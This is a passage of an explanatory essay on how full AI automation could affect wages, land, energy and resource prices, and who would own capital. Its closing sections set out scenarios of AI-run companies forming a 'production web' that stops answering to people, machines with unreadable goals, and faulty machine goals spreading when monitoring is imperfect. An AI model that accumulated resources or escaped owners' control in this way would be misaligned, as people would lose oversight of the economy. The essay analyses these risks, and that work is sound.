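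Average wages also don't show the large differences between workers. In Korinek and Suh's model with workers of differing skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while automation devalues the work of most others.

### Paid for the computing they save

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from the other end and asks where wages settle after AI can do all work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of each kind of work as

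*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the work that people do, *Q* is the computing power devoted to it, and α is how much computing it takes to match one person. For physical work, he lets *Q* include the energy that machines use.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He calls other work "supplementary", and his examples include crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. An economy that grows indefinitely has to automate every bottleneck, because the limited number of people would otherwise hold back growth. People might keep some of the supplementary work.

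When machines can do every job, a person's wage equals the value of the computing power their work saves. Suppose matching a person takes 2 units of computing for translation and 10 for nursing. Someone who could do either job would become a nurse and earn the value of 10 units, because their work would free that much computing for other uses. A person doing work that nobody had automated would earn less than the cost of automating it, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing is never free.

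But wages stop rising with output. As the amount of computing grows, the labour share falls towards zero, because it can't exceed human brains' share of the combined computing power of brains and machines. Restrepo puts a brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, so 8 billion people supply at least roughly 10^26. He cites an estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. A single year's sales of advanced chips now add more than that, but machine computing power would still need to grow thousands of times over to match people's. The labour share in his model therefore ends up close to zero, but getting there might take decades.

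Restrepo finds that wages would on average be higher than before AI could do everything. His result differs from a ceiling of a few dollars an hour because production in his model needs only people and computing, not land or lorries and factories that somebody else owns. In the model, people could always go on producing among themselves what they produced before, so trading with machines can only add to their total income. In reality, an American worker's $30 an hour depends on a large stock of equipment, and the owners of that equipment could let robots use it instead.

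### Below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett adds land to the calculation in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He writes output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *L* is labour, including the work of machines that can replace people, *K* is equipment and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling everything doubles output. But nobody can double the land, so doubling only labour and equipment less than doubles output, and each worker adds less than before.

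How much less depends on the exponents. The table uses invented ones, 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for equipment and 0.1 for land.

| What grows | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Labour 100-fold, equipment unchanged | 16% |
| Labour and equipment both 100-fold | 63% |
| Labour and equipment both 10,000-fold | 40% |
| Labour and equipment both 100-fold, technology doubles | 126% |

Wages fall most when machine workers multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AI can do every job. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits. But he also thinks AI could speed up construction and invention enough to keep wages up, perhaps for many years. The last row of the table shows that keeping wages up takes little new technology while land is a minor input.

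His pessimism is about the long run, when invention slows down. Technology can't improve forever, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding machines to the same land lowers wages.

When people do all the work, wages can't stay below the subsistence level for long, because people die, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. Machines would prevent this recovery, because they could replace the missing workers at any wage above their own upkeep, which Barnett expects to be lower than a person's. Landowners could also use farmland for more computers, which would make food more expensive as wages fell.

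Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are guesses that already account for laws protecting human workers and for customers who prefer them. They cover only wages, not income from property or the state.

Physical limits mean that progress must end some day, but not necessarily within a century. The case for 2125 is stronger if machine industry grows as fast as Binder expects. An economy that doubled every year would multiply its output by 10^30 in a century, so it would reach its limits well before 2125. The 20-year forecast is less secure. With the exponents in the table and no new technology, labour and equipment would have to grow 10-billion-fold, which takes about 33 doublings, before wages fell to a tenth of their starting level. A fall below subsistence by 2045 would therefore probably need a severe shortage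 of equipment, or land that was much harder to do without than this equation assumes.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would, even if others do it better.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 20 chairs or bake 100 loaves, and a person can make 1 chair or bake 2 loaves. Making a chair takes the time in which the machine could have baked 5 loaves, or the person 2. If there are enough machines to make both goods, competition between their owners sets the price of a chair at 5 loaves. The person can then earn 5 loaves an hour by making chairs, instead of 2 by baking.

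The person gains from trade and has a job. But if food, clothes and housing cost the equivalent of 100 loaves a day, the person would have to work 20 hours a day to afford them. Barnett makes this point against economists who treat comparative advantage as a guarantee about wages. It guarantees only that both sides do better than they would alone.

Trade can leave people better off than working alone, but that helps little if they could produce nothing alone. Baking even 2 loaves takes flour and an oven. A person who owns neither has to compete for them with the machines' owners, who can afford to offer more. If the owners bid up the price of wheat land, the person may end up with less than 2 loaves for an hour's work, despite having a comparative advantage in making chairs.

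*What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, claims that machines would not necessarily do every job even if they were better at all of them. That may be true, but the remaining jobs might pay very little. Where the minimum wage is higher than the cost of a machine, people would be unemployed instead of badly paid.

Employing people also costs more than their wages, because someone has to train them and correct their mistakes. Byrnes compares people to a moody seven-year-old, whom an AI chief executive would never hire if another copy of itself cost less. The child has a comparative advantage in some task, but an employer would lose money trying to find out which one.

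### More machines for each worker

For two centuries, more machinery has meant higher wages, and some economists expect this to continue after full automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theory and found that full automation would greatly speed up growth and reduce the labour share. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, so they could rise or fall. If output grew 100-fold while the labour share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total wages would rise by two-thirds. If the share fell to 0.1 percent, total wages would fall to a sixth of their original level.

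Wages depend largely on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or only very good ones. Suppose an economy's output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is machines and *L* is people. Machines alone can produce everything, and output grows without limit as they accumulate. The wage is 1 + √(*K*/*L*), so it rises from 11 when there are 100 machines per person to 101 when there are 10,000. Labour's share of output falls to about 1 percent, but people still earn far more from work than before. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, so that output is *K* + *L*, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are.

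Even if robots are imperfect substitutes for people, that doesn't help a worker whose equipment goes to a robot. Suppose a lorry earns $20 for each hour on the road. A robot driver that costs $1.10 an hour can drive it 22 hours a day, leaving the owner about $416. A person who drives for 10 hours brings in $200, so the owner would make less than with the robot even if that person worked for free. Three people sharing shifts could also drive the lorry 22 hours a day, but to match what the robot leaves the owner, their combined pay could be only about $24 a day.

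This holds only while lorries are scarce. If robot factories made so many that some stood idle, an owner would lose nothing by letting a person drive an idle one. Abundant equipment can therefore protect workers, unless its owners find something more profitable to make from the same steel.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers care who does the work. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, but spectators still watch human tournaments. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that if society reserves enough of these jobs for people, wages can keep rising even after machines can do every job. Slowing automation can also raise wages in their model, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output.

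A small share of spending could support many people. If the economy grew twentyfold and its owners spent 5 percent of their income on services provided by people, workers would together earn as much as today's whole output, nearly twice what they earn now, even though the labour share would have fallen from over half to 5 percent.

Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human worker. He imagines an AI therapist that has the skills of the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still choose a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". These examples are strong because patients mainly want to get well, but the argument is weaker for chess, weddings and religious services, where human participation is part of what people want.

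Byrnes has a different objection, which is that human services can pass money between people but don't bring any in from the machine economy. If people earned money only by serving each other and bought their food and goods from machine-owned firms, their money would gradually run out. Workers would have customers only if some people owned capital or received support. The jobs would still have value, since a rich owner's taste for live music is a real source of income for musicians, but workers would depend on how many owners there are and what they like.

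### What happened to horses

People who expect wages to collapse often compare human workers with horses. Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to displace workers as they had displaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, then fell to about 3 million by 1960. In England, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below 2 million by 1924.

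Railways replaced horses over long distances, but they also brought more goods to stations, and horses hauled those goods the rest of the way. For most of a century, machines therefore seemed to create work for horses. Then lorries and tractors took over the remaining tasks. Clark observes that some wage would have kept every horse employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages likewise rise while machines do part of the work and collapse when they can do nearly all of it.

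But the comparison with horses fails in several ways. Horses could not retrain, while people have moved from farms to factories and then to offices. That advantage would disappear if machines learned every new job first. The number of horses also fell because their owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. Human parents choose whether to have children, and in most countries the law protects people who can't support themselves.

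When tractors replaced horses, the horses owned nothing and could not vote, so they received no share of the profits. Many people own land, houses or shares that would gain value in a machine economy, and people without such assets can vote to tax the owners. Even horses did better when people were willing to pay for their company. The United States has more than 6 million today, twice as many as in 1960, and owners keep most of them for riding and sport.

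For people who own nothing and live under a government that doesn't need their votes, the comparison is much closer.

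## How machines and people compete for land, energy and materials

A wage of $1.10 an hour would be no hardship if robots also made everything a worker bought very cheap. But they could not do that for anything that depends on land or other resources in fixed supply. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels for a data centre, so whoever wants the wheat has to pay at least as much for the field as the data centre's owner would. Korinek modelled this competition, with people and machines depending on the same land.

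### One model for people and machines

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) treats both people and machines as users of resources that supply work in return. In the model, each population's growth rate depends on how much output each member gets. Both populations stay constant when their members get just enough output, which is the subsistence level for people and the cost of upkeep for machines.

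In the simplest version of the model, output is

*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α)

where *T* is the amount of land, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how much work each person and machine does, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Machines are perfect substitutes for people.

The numbers of people (*L*ₕ) and machines (*L*ₘ) stay constant when output (*Y*) exactly covers what they need, so that *Y* = *s*ₕ*L*ₕ + *s*ₘ*L*ₘ, where *s*ₕ is a person's subsistence level and *s*ₘ is a machine's upkeep. Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this equation, and Korinek plots them as a curve he calls the absorption frontier. One end of the curve is the largest number of people the land can support, and the other is an economy of machines alone.

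Human and machine workers earn only what their work adds to output, so an economy's position on the frontier depends on who gets the rent from the land. At the human end, machines receive their upkeep and people receive everything else. People might own the machines, or the machines might be, in Korinek's phrase, "emancipated but broke". At the machine end, the rent pays for more machines. Those machines would still need power and spare parts, so Korinek rejects the idea that production would stop without human buyers.

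Machines can also increase the number of people the land supports. Suppose it already supports as many people as it can without machines. One more machine then adds more than its upkeep if

(1 − α) × *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ

The right-hand side is a person's work per unit of food and other necessities. The left-hand side is the same ratio for a machine, multiplied by 1 − α because a newcomer to crowded land adds less than the average worker. Korinek calls machines that meet this condition symbiotic, because they leave a surplus that can feed more people. If the condition fails, each machine uses more than it adds, so the land supports fewer people.

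### A worked example

Suppose output is labour to the power 0.7 times land to the power 0.3. A machine does three people's work and needs 5 a day for upkeep, while a person needs 3 a day to live. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.42 and the right-hand side is 0.33, so these machines are symbiotic. The table shows what happens to 100 people on 100,000 plots of land once anyone can build such machines.

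| Per day | Before machines | After machines multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 1,816 |
| Output | 794 | 13,210 |
| Wage for one person | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Total wages | 556 | 167 |
| Machine upkeep | 0 | 9,080 |
| Rent to landowners | 238 | 3,963 |

As on the invented farm, investors keep adding machines until the last one earns only its upkeep of 5. A person does a third as much work as a machine and so earns about 1.7, which is not enough to live on. Landowners receive 30 percent of output however many machines there are, so their rent has risen nearly 17-fold along with output. Split equally among the 100 people, the rent would come to about 40 a day each.

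On the absorption frontier, the land could support at most 2,568 people at subsistence without machines. With 859 machines and all the rent going to people, it could support 2,972, or 16 percent more. If the rent goes to machines instead, the same technology leaves the land with 6,073 machines and no people. If a machine's upkeep were above 6.3, the land would support the most people with no machines at all.

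Land's share stays at 30 percent only because of the form of this equation. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, expect the share to rise over time if machines and labour are harder to substitute for land than the equation assumes. Growth would then depend on how fast technology raised output from the same land.

The timing also depends heavily on land's share. In the example, total labour, human and machine, has to double about 6 times before the wage falls to 1.7. If land's share were 10 percent instead of 30, total labour would have to double more than 17 times.

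Even a small role for land can change wages in the long run. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land, that earns 10 percent of output to their model of gradual automation, an endless supply of hard tasks no longer keeps wages rising. Wages peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. Limited land reduces the return on building more machines, so there are eventually too few machines to keep human work scarce.

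By contrast, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an economy where machines can do all work, but leaves out land. Korinek concludes that growth would have no bottleneck if every input could be reproduced. Whether people could keep their living standards without owning anything therefore depends partly on which inputs are fixed and how soon they run short.

### The Malthusian race

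The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would grow until food ran short. Korinek and Stiglitz extend the idea to two populations, people and machines, that compete for resources. People need about as much food and shelter as they always have, while engineers keep getting more work out of each unit of the energy, silicon and metal that machines need. Computing power per dollar, for example, has doubled roughly every two years.

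In the example, halving machine upkeep from 5 to 2.5 halves the human wage to 0.8. About ten times as many machines become worth running, and the rent of each plot rises fivefold. If upkeep kept halving, people without land would fall further behind with each halving, even if nobody intended to harm them.

People would probably gain at first, because the first machines would mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and would make other goods cheaper. Programmers, patent holders and others whose skills or property helped to improve AI would do especially well. Competition for land and energy would become fierce only once there were many more machines, and rising prices would then make both unaffordable for people with ordinary incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect mass starvation, but they think the population could fall because too few couples could afford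 the space and education they wanted for their children.

In Korinek's model, if machines keep becoming more productive, the human population and wages both fall towards zero in the long run. This does not happen if people keep all the rent, so that machines never own anything, if machines have no use for the land and other fixed factors that people's food and homes require, or if machines need something that only human workers can make. A self-sufficient robot economy would rule out the third exception by definition. How long the second would hold depends on how much land and energy the machines use.

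### What food would cost

Suppose a day's food for one person takes the use of 100 plots and a quarter of a day's human work, which a machine could do instead. The table shows how the price of this food changes through the example, ignoring the small effect of setting land aside for food.

| Per day | Before machines | Machine upkeep of 5 | Machine upkeep of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the land | 0.24 | 3.96 | 19.97 |
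| Work | 1.39 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Price of the food | 1.63 | 4.38 | 20.18 |
| Days of food that a day's wage buys | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Food gets more expensive even as farm work gets cheaper, because other uses of the land become so profitable. Housing faces the same competition for land. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers whose wages did not fall could still be worse off if rich owners took the homes near city centres and everyone else had to commute further.

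Land rents can rise or fall when machines make goods cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a fixed amount of land and a fixed supply of an ordinary good, which people can either consume or put into automated production. Land rent is a constant multiple of the amount left to consume. Suppose there are 100 units of the ordinary good, automated production uses 60, and the multiple is 1, so land rent is 40. If automated production becomes twice as efficient and people buy 20% more of its output, it uses 36 units and rent rises to 64. If they instead buy three times as much, it uses 90 units and rent falls to 10.

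Song is right that cheap production alone doesn't determine rents. But the automated goods in his model need no land, so his result has little bearing on machines that compete with farms for land. He also used AI extensively to write the paper, which states that the proofs still need a final human check.

Food can also be produced without fields. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and a Finnish company, Solar Foods, makes a protein powder from them. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, a person's daily food would take about 14 kilowatt-hours, which about 15 square metres of solar panels could supply. The world now uses nearly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Nobody has shown that people could live on such food alone, or make it cheaply, but the possibility limits how far land prices could push up food prices.

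On energy alone, people would also compete closely with the first robots. Binder's robot and its share of a server use about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. A person who worked eight hours a day and ate bacteria that took 14 kilowatt-hours a day to produce would use about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. People would fall behind as machines became more efficient, and they need much more than food.

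### Ores and oil

Some resources that look fixed are only slow to expand. Korinek and Suh expect a shortage of chips and chip factories at first, but more of both can be made. They count land, minerals and sunlight as fixed and suggest that matter or energy might be the ultimate limit. In Song's model, even a fixed input earns almost no rent once technology makes it productive enough, while a hard limit on total output keeps earning rent as long as people want more than the limit allows.

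Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size of today's would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of iron, which is plentiful. Copper is scarcer. Miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5 percent copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would be digging ore with about 0.15 percent and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, most of the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and Binder cites estimates that extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

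Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and it makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Other metals have no good replacement for some uses. Dysprosium, for example, helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, and to get more of it miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. One of Binder's readers calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Binder finds that poorer ores would cut the growth rate only slightly for the first several doublings, from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

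Oil would run short much sooner than metal. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover roughly 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that doubling all the world's buildings and machines would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and multiplying them by five would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support far more growth than that, but burning so much would be disastrous for the climate.

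After its first doubling or two, a machine economy would have to run mostly on electricity from sources other than fossil fuels, such as solar or nuclear power, and would grow more slowly as a result. Replacing all fossil fuels would raise electricity demand by about 42 percent even before the economy grew.

### Sunlight and heat

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,100 times as much. Energy use could therefore double nearly 13 times before it matched the sunlight. Korinek and Stiglitz put today's use at about 0.1 percent of the sunlight, which would leave room for only ten doublings, but by the figures above it is closer to 0.02 percent.

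The table shows how long an economy would take to reach various levels of energy use if its energy use doubled each time its output did. It uses Binder's doubling times of 1.2 years if owners reinvest everything and 2.2 years if they consume part of the output. The table counts time from when growth reaches full speed.

| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat released per square metre of the Earth's surface (watts) | Years if output doubles every 1.2 years | Years if it doubles every 2.2 years |
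|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.3 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 13 | 164,000 | 320 | 16 | 29 |

If energy use grew by 2 percent a year instead, 13 doublings would take about 450 years, so the limit matters within a lifetime only if growth is as fast as Binder expects.

Waste heat would cause trouble long before 13 doublings, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today this heat is tiny compared with the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which is about 3 watts per square metre. After six doublings of energy use, waste heat would have nearly as strong an effect, and would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. After eight, the extra warming would be nearly 8°C. People and their crops could not cope with that, though many machines could.

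These figures apply if the energy comes from nuclear power or from fuels in the ground. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But in a bright desert, sand reflects about a third of the sunlight and a panel reflects less than a tenth. A panel there that turns a fifth of the light into electricity therefore adds at least as much heat as it supplies in power. Panels on dark ground or the sea would add much less.

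A solar panel with 20 percent efficiency supplies an average of about 38 watts per square metre of land. At that rate, five doublings would require about 17 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than all the world's cropland. Eight would require an area equal to nine-tenths of all land. The panels could go in deserts and on the sea first, so five doublings wouldn't have to displace farming. But competition for ordinary farmland could begin within a decade or two of full-speed growth, even if data centres and factories took up very little room.

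Feeding people might take only a small part of this energy. Ten billion people living on food made from electricity would need about 6 terawatts, less than 1 percent of what the economy would use after five doublings. Leaving people enough would be physically easy, but the difficulty would be making sure they could pay for it or had a right to it.

### Room beyond the Earth

Machines might expand into space more easily than people, since they need no air, water or mild weather. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) imagines a machine industry that, like Ellery's lunar factories, would import precision parts from Earth until it could make its own. He suggests Mars because it has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen as well as common metals. He thinks building this industry would take decades or perhaps a century, even with much better robots. An economy that doubled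 every year or two would reach the Earth's limits sooner.

Companies are planning to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time. In November 2025 Google announced that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators to approve up to a million satellites for computing. These plans would move some demand for power into orbit, but the factories, launch sites and people would remain on Earth.

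Expanding into space would only delay the limits. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use, so energy use could double about 44 times before reaching the Sun's output. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take 53 years. Machines would then have to travel to other stars for more energy. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth for long.

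Potapov argues that the best places for machines are not necessarily the best places for people. If he is right, a machine economy could grow for a long time without needing much farmland. But land on Earth is close to existing factories, power lines and ports, so machine owners would have reason to use it first.

### Electricity, land and water today

In 2018 Korinek listed signs that machines were already taking up more of the economy's resources, including the rising prices of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley. Electricity is now the clearest example. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their use to more than double by 2030. They used 4.4 percent of the electricity in the United States in 2023, about a quarter in Virginia that year, and 22 percent in Ireland in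 2024. Not all of this was for AI, since data centres also store files and run websites.

The best-documented effect on prices comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year, and both auctions held in 2025 hit a price cap of about $330. The grid's independent market monitor calculated that the auction that set the $270 price would have cost $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion without existing and planned data centres. Household bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in June 2025, which state officials blamed mainly on that auction.

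Growing demand for electricity doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted retail prices tended to fall in the American states where demand grew most, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. That works while the grid has spare capacity, but PJM's prices rose because demand was growing faster than companies could connect new power plants. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold an auction in which technology companies would pay for new plants, and Microsoft promised to pay rates that covered the full cost of its power. Electricity is therefore scarce in the short run because construction and permitting are slow, whereas scarcity in Korinek's model is permanent.

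Data centres still use little land, but some of it has become very expensive. Plots in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, have sold for more than $2 million an acre, over 300 times the average price of American cropland. Builders pay this because the sites are close to power lines and fibre-optic cables. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning of about 2,000 acres for data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in a neighbouring county. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed pausing new data centres.

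Water causes similar disputes, usually local, although data centres use little of it nationally. American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, roughly what the country's farmers take for irrigation in three and a half hours. The power plants that supplied them used over ten times as much. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre project into the city, after residents objected to the water and power it would use.

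Today's data centres serve human customers, so these disputes are mostly between people who want different things from the same grid or river. Voters could also block projects or make their owners pay more. The machines in Korinek's race might not serve human customers, and voters might not be able to control them.

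## How machines could come to hold resources

Some people doubt that machines could end up with most of the economy's resources. They argue that if robots took every job, workers would have no money, companies would have no customers, and production would stop.

The hypothetical two-industry economy that doubles every year sells everything it makes without any human customers. If a machine costs $2 and a unit of energy costs $1, both industries earn the same return.

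| | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sells this year's output | 100 machines for $200 | 100 units of energy for $100 |
| Buys inputs for next year | 60 machines and 80 units of energy for $200 | 40 machines and 20 units of energy for $100 |
| Makes next year | 200 machines | 200 units of energy |

The two industries buy all 100 machines and all 100 units of energy from each other and from themselves, and each spends exactly what it earns.

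Economists can overlook this kind of demand because textbooks treat people as consumers and machines as investments. In Korinek's model, machines use up resources much as people do, so their upkeep and growth also count as demand, and "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

The objection still has some force while people own the companies and choose what they make. Few owners would want factories that only ever produced more factories, because they invest so that they, their heirs or their favourite causes can spend the money later. If workers lost their wages, companies that made cheap shoes would lose customers, and production would still serve people, but only those with money. Materials and robots would go to whatever the owners wanted, such as yachts or medical research, though the economy could go through a slump while it adjusted.

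Machines would then end up with the resources only if owners wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake, if competition forced owners to keep reinvesting, or if people no longer made the decisions. In a June interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel raised the possibility that some people or AI systems value wealth for itself.

### Saving

Suppose Ann and Ben each own $1 million of robot factories that return 25 percent a year. Ann saves 20 percent of that income, so her capital grows by 5 percent a year. Ben saves 80 percent, so his grows by 20 percent.

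| Year | Ann's capital | Ben's capital | Ben's share | Ann's yearly spending | Ben's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $1.6 million | $6.2 million | 79% | $330,000 | $310,000 |
| 20 | $2.7 million | $38 million | 94% | $530,000 | $1.9 million |
| 30 | $4.3 million | $237 million | 98% | $860,000 | $11.9 million |

Ann's spending more than quadruples. But if she and Ben both want the same piece of land, he can easily outbid her.

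The higher the return, the faster Ben's share of the capital grows. He would take about 75 years to own 90 percent of their capital at a return of 5 percent, 16 or 17 years at 25 percent, and 8 years at 60 percent. In today's economy, his saving would push the return down, but this would no longer happen once machines can do every job.

Korinek lists patience and higher productivity among the ways machines could gain resources under ordinary property law. A machine that owned capital could reinvest all of its income, provided the return is measured after upkeep. Suppose machines started with 1 percent of all capital and earned the same 25 percent annual return as people. They would own half of all capital after about 26 years if people saved 20 percent of their income, 44 years if people saved half, and 113 years if people saved 80 percent. If the machines also invested better and earned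 30 percent, the 113 years would fall to 57. Patience alone would be a slow way to overtake thrifty people, and it would not work for machines that owned nothing to begin with.

### Who would own the capital

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to human owners. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers.

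Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With full automation, they expect income inequality to reach something like 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

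That is higher than today's wealth inequality because the assets that would gain most are the most unequally owned. The richest 10 percent of American households own 93 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which can't be used to make robots or chips. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so most of its value doesn't come from land that a robot factory might need.

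Inequality would then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. People without an inheritance can still get rich by founding a company, but that would end once AI systems could do it better, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

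Trammell and Patel argue that the world would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and bound their heirs to do the same. They think a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a capital tax would then stop inequality from becoming extreme. The argument relies on assumptions about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who earns higher returns and who really pays a tax, and these can fail separately. For instance, if everybody saved the same fraction and earned the same return, labour's share could fall to zero and inequality would be very high but stable.

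In *Dos Capital*, thezvi complains that debates like this one often rest on unstated assumptions. One assumption in the essay is that the owners will be people. A reader objected that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know first which ones would be profitable. Ordinary investors could not keep up by buying a little of everything.

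Trammell and Patel assume that anyone with enough money could buy the best AI investment advice. If they are right, human clients would benefit from the AI systems' better information. For the wealth to go to the AI systems instead, they would have to invest on their own behalf, or run companies that no longer answer to their shareholders.

### Companies that trade without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how companies might stop answering to people. In his story, nobody gives machines control on purpose, and no single AI system seizes it.

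The process could begin with software that helps managers and turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that keep human managers would make decisions more slowly and fall behind, so they would copy the automated ones. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* describes the same process, in which chief executives eventually keep little more than their titles. This is the most believable step because each company has its own reason to take it. But it requires AI to run companies better than people do, and in 2025 a Claude model lost money running a small shop.

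The automated companies then do more and more business with each other, because they can agree deals faster. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with others whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a "production web", which can operate without input from outside companies. It would be a self-sufficient robot economy, so it would also need robots that can repair one another, which robots can't yet do.

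The web might even be a single company. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and sometimes shirk. AI agents might do neither, so an economy of many specialised companies could suddenly become one with a few very large companies operating in many industries.

Critch next supposes that the companies' goals differ from what people want. Each company roughly aims to maximise production, but its real goal is encoded in a large neural network that nobody can read, trained on what worked in the early days. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, gives a reason to doubt that competition would weed out companies with harmful goals.

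In the model, each company owns one machine, and the machine's software sets how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people. If the machine makes one replacement for itself, people get everything else. If a small error caused one machine in a thousand to make 1.01 replacements instead, and nothing held the faulty machines back, they would outnumber the others after about 700 generations.

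If buyers could see exactly what the software did, they would pay less for faulty machines and companies would use them less, so the fault would disappear. But if buyers only see an imperfect signal, such as a noisy measure of output, small faults are hard to detect. Making a fault ten times smaller also makes its copying advantage about ten times smaller, but the market penalty shrinks much more. Small faults therefore spread and accumulate. Unless the signal is perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

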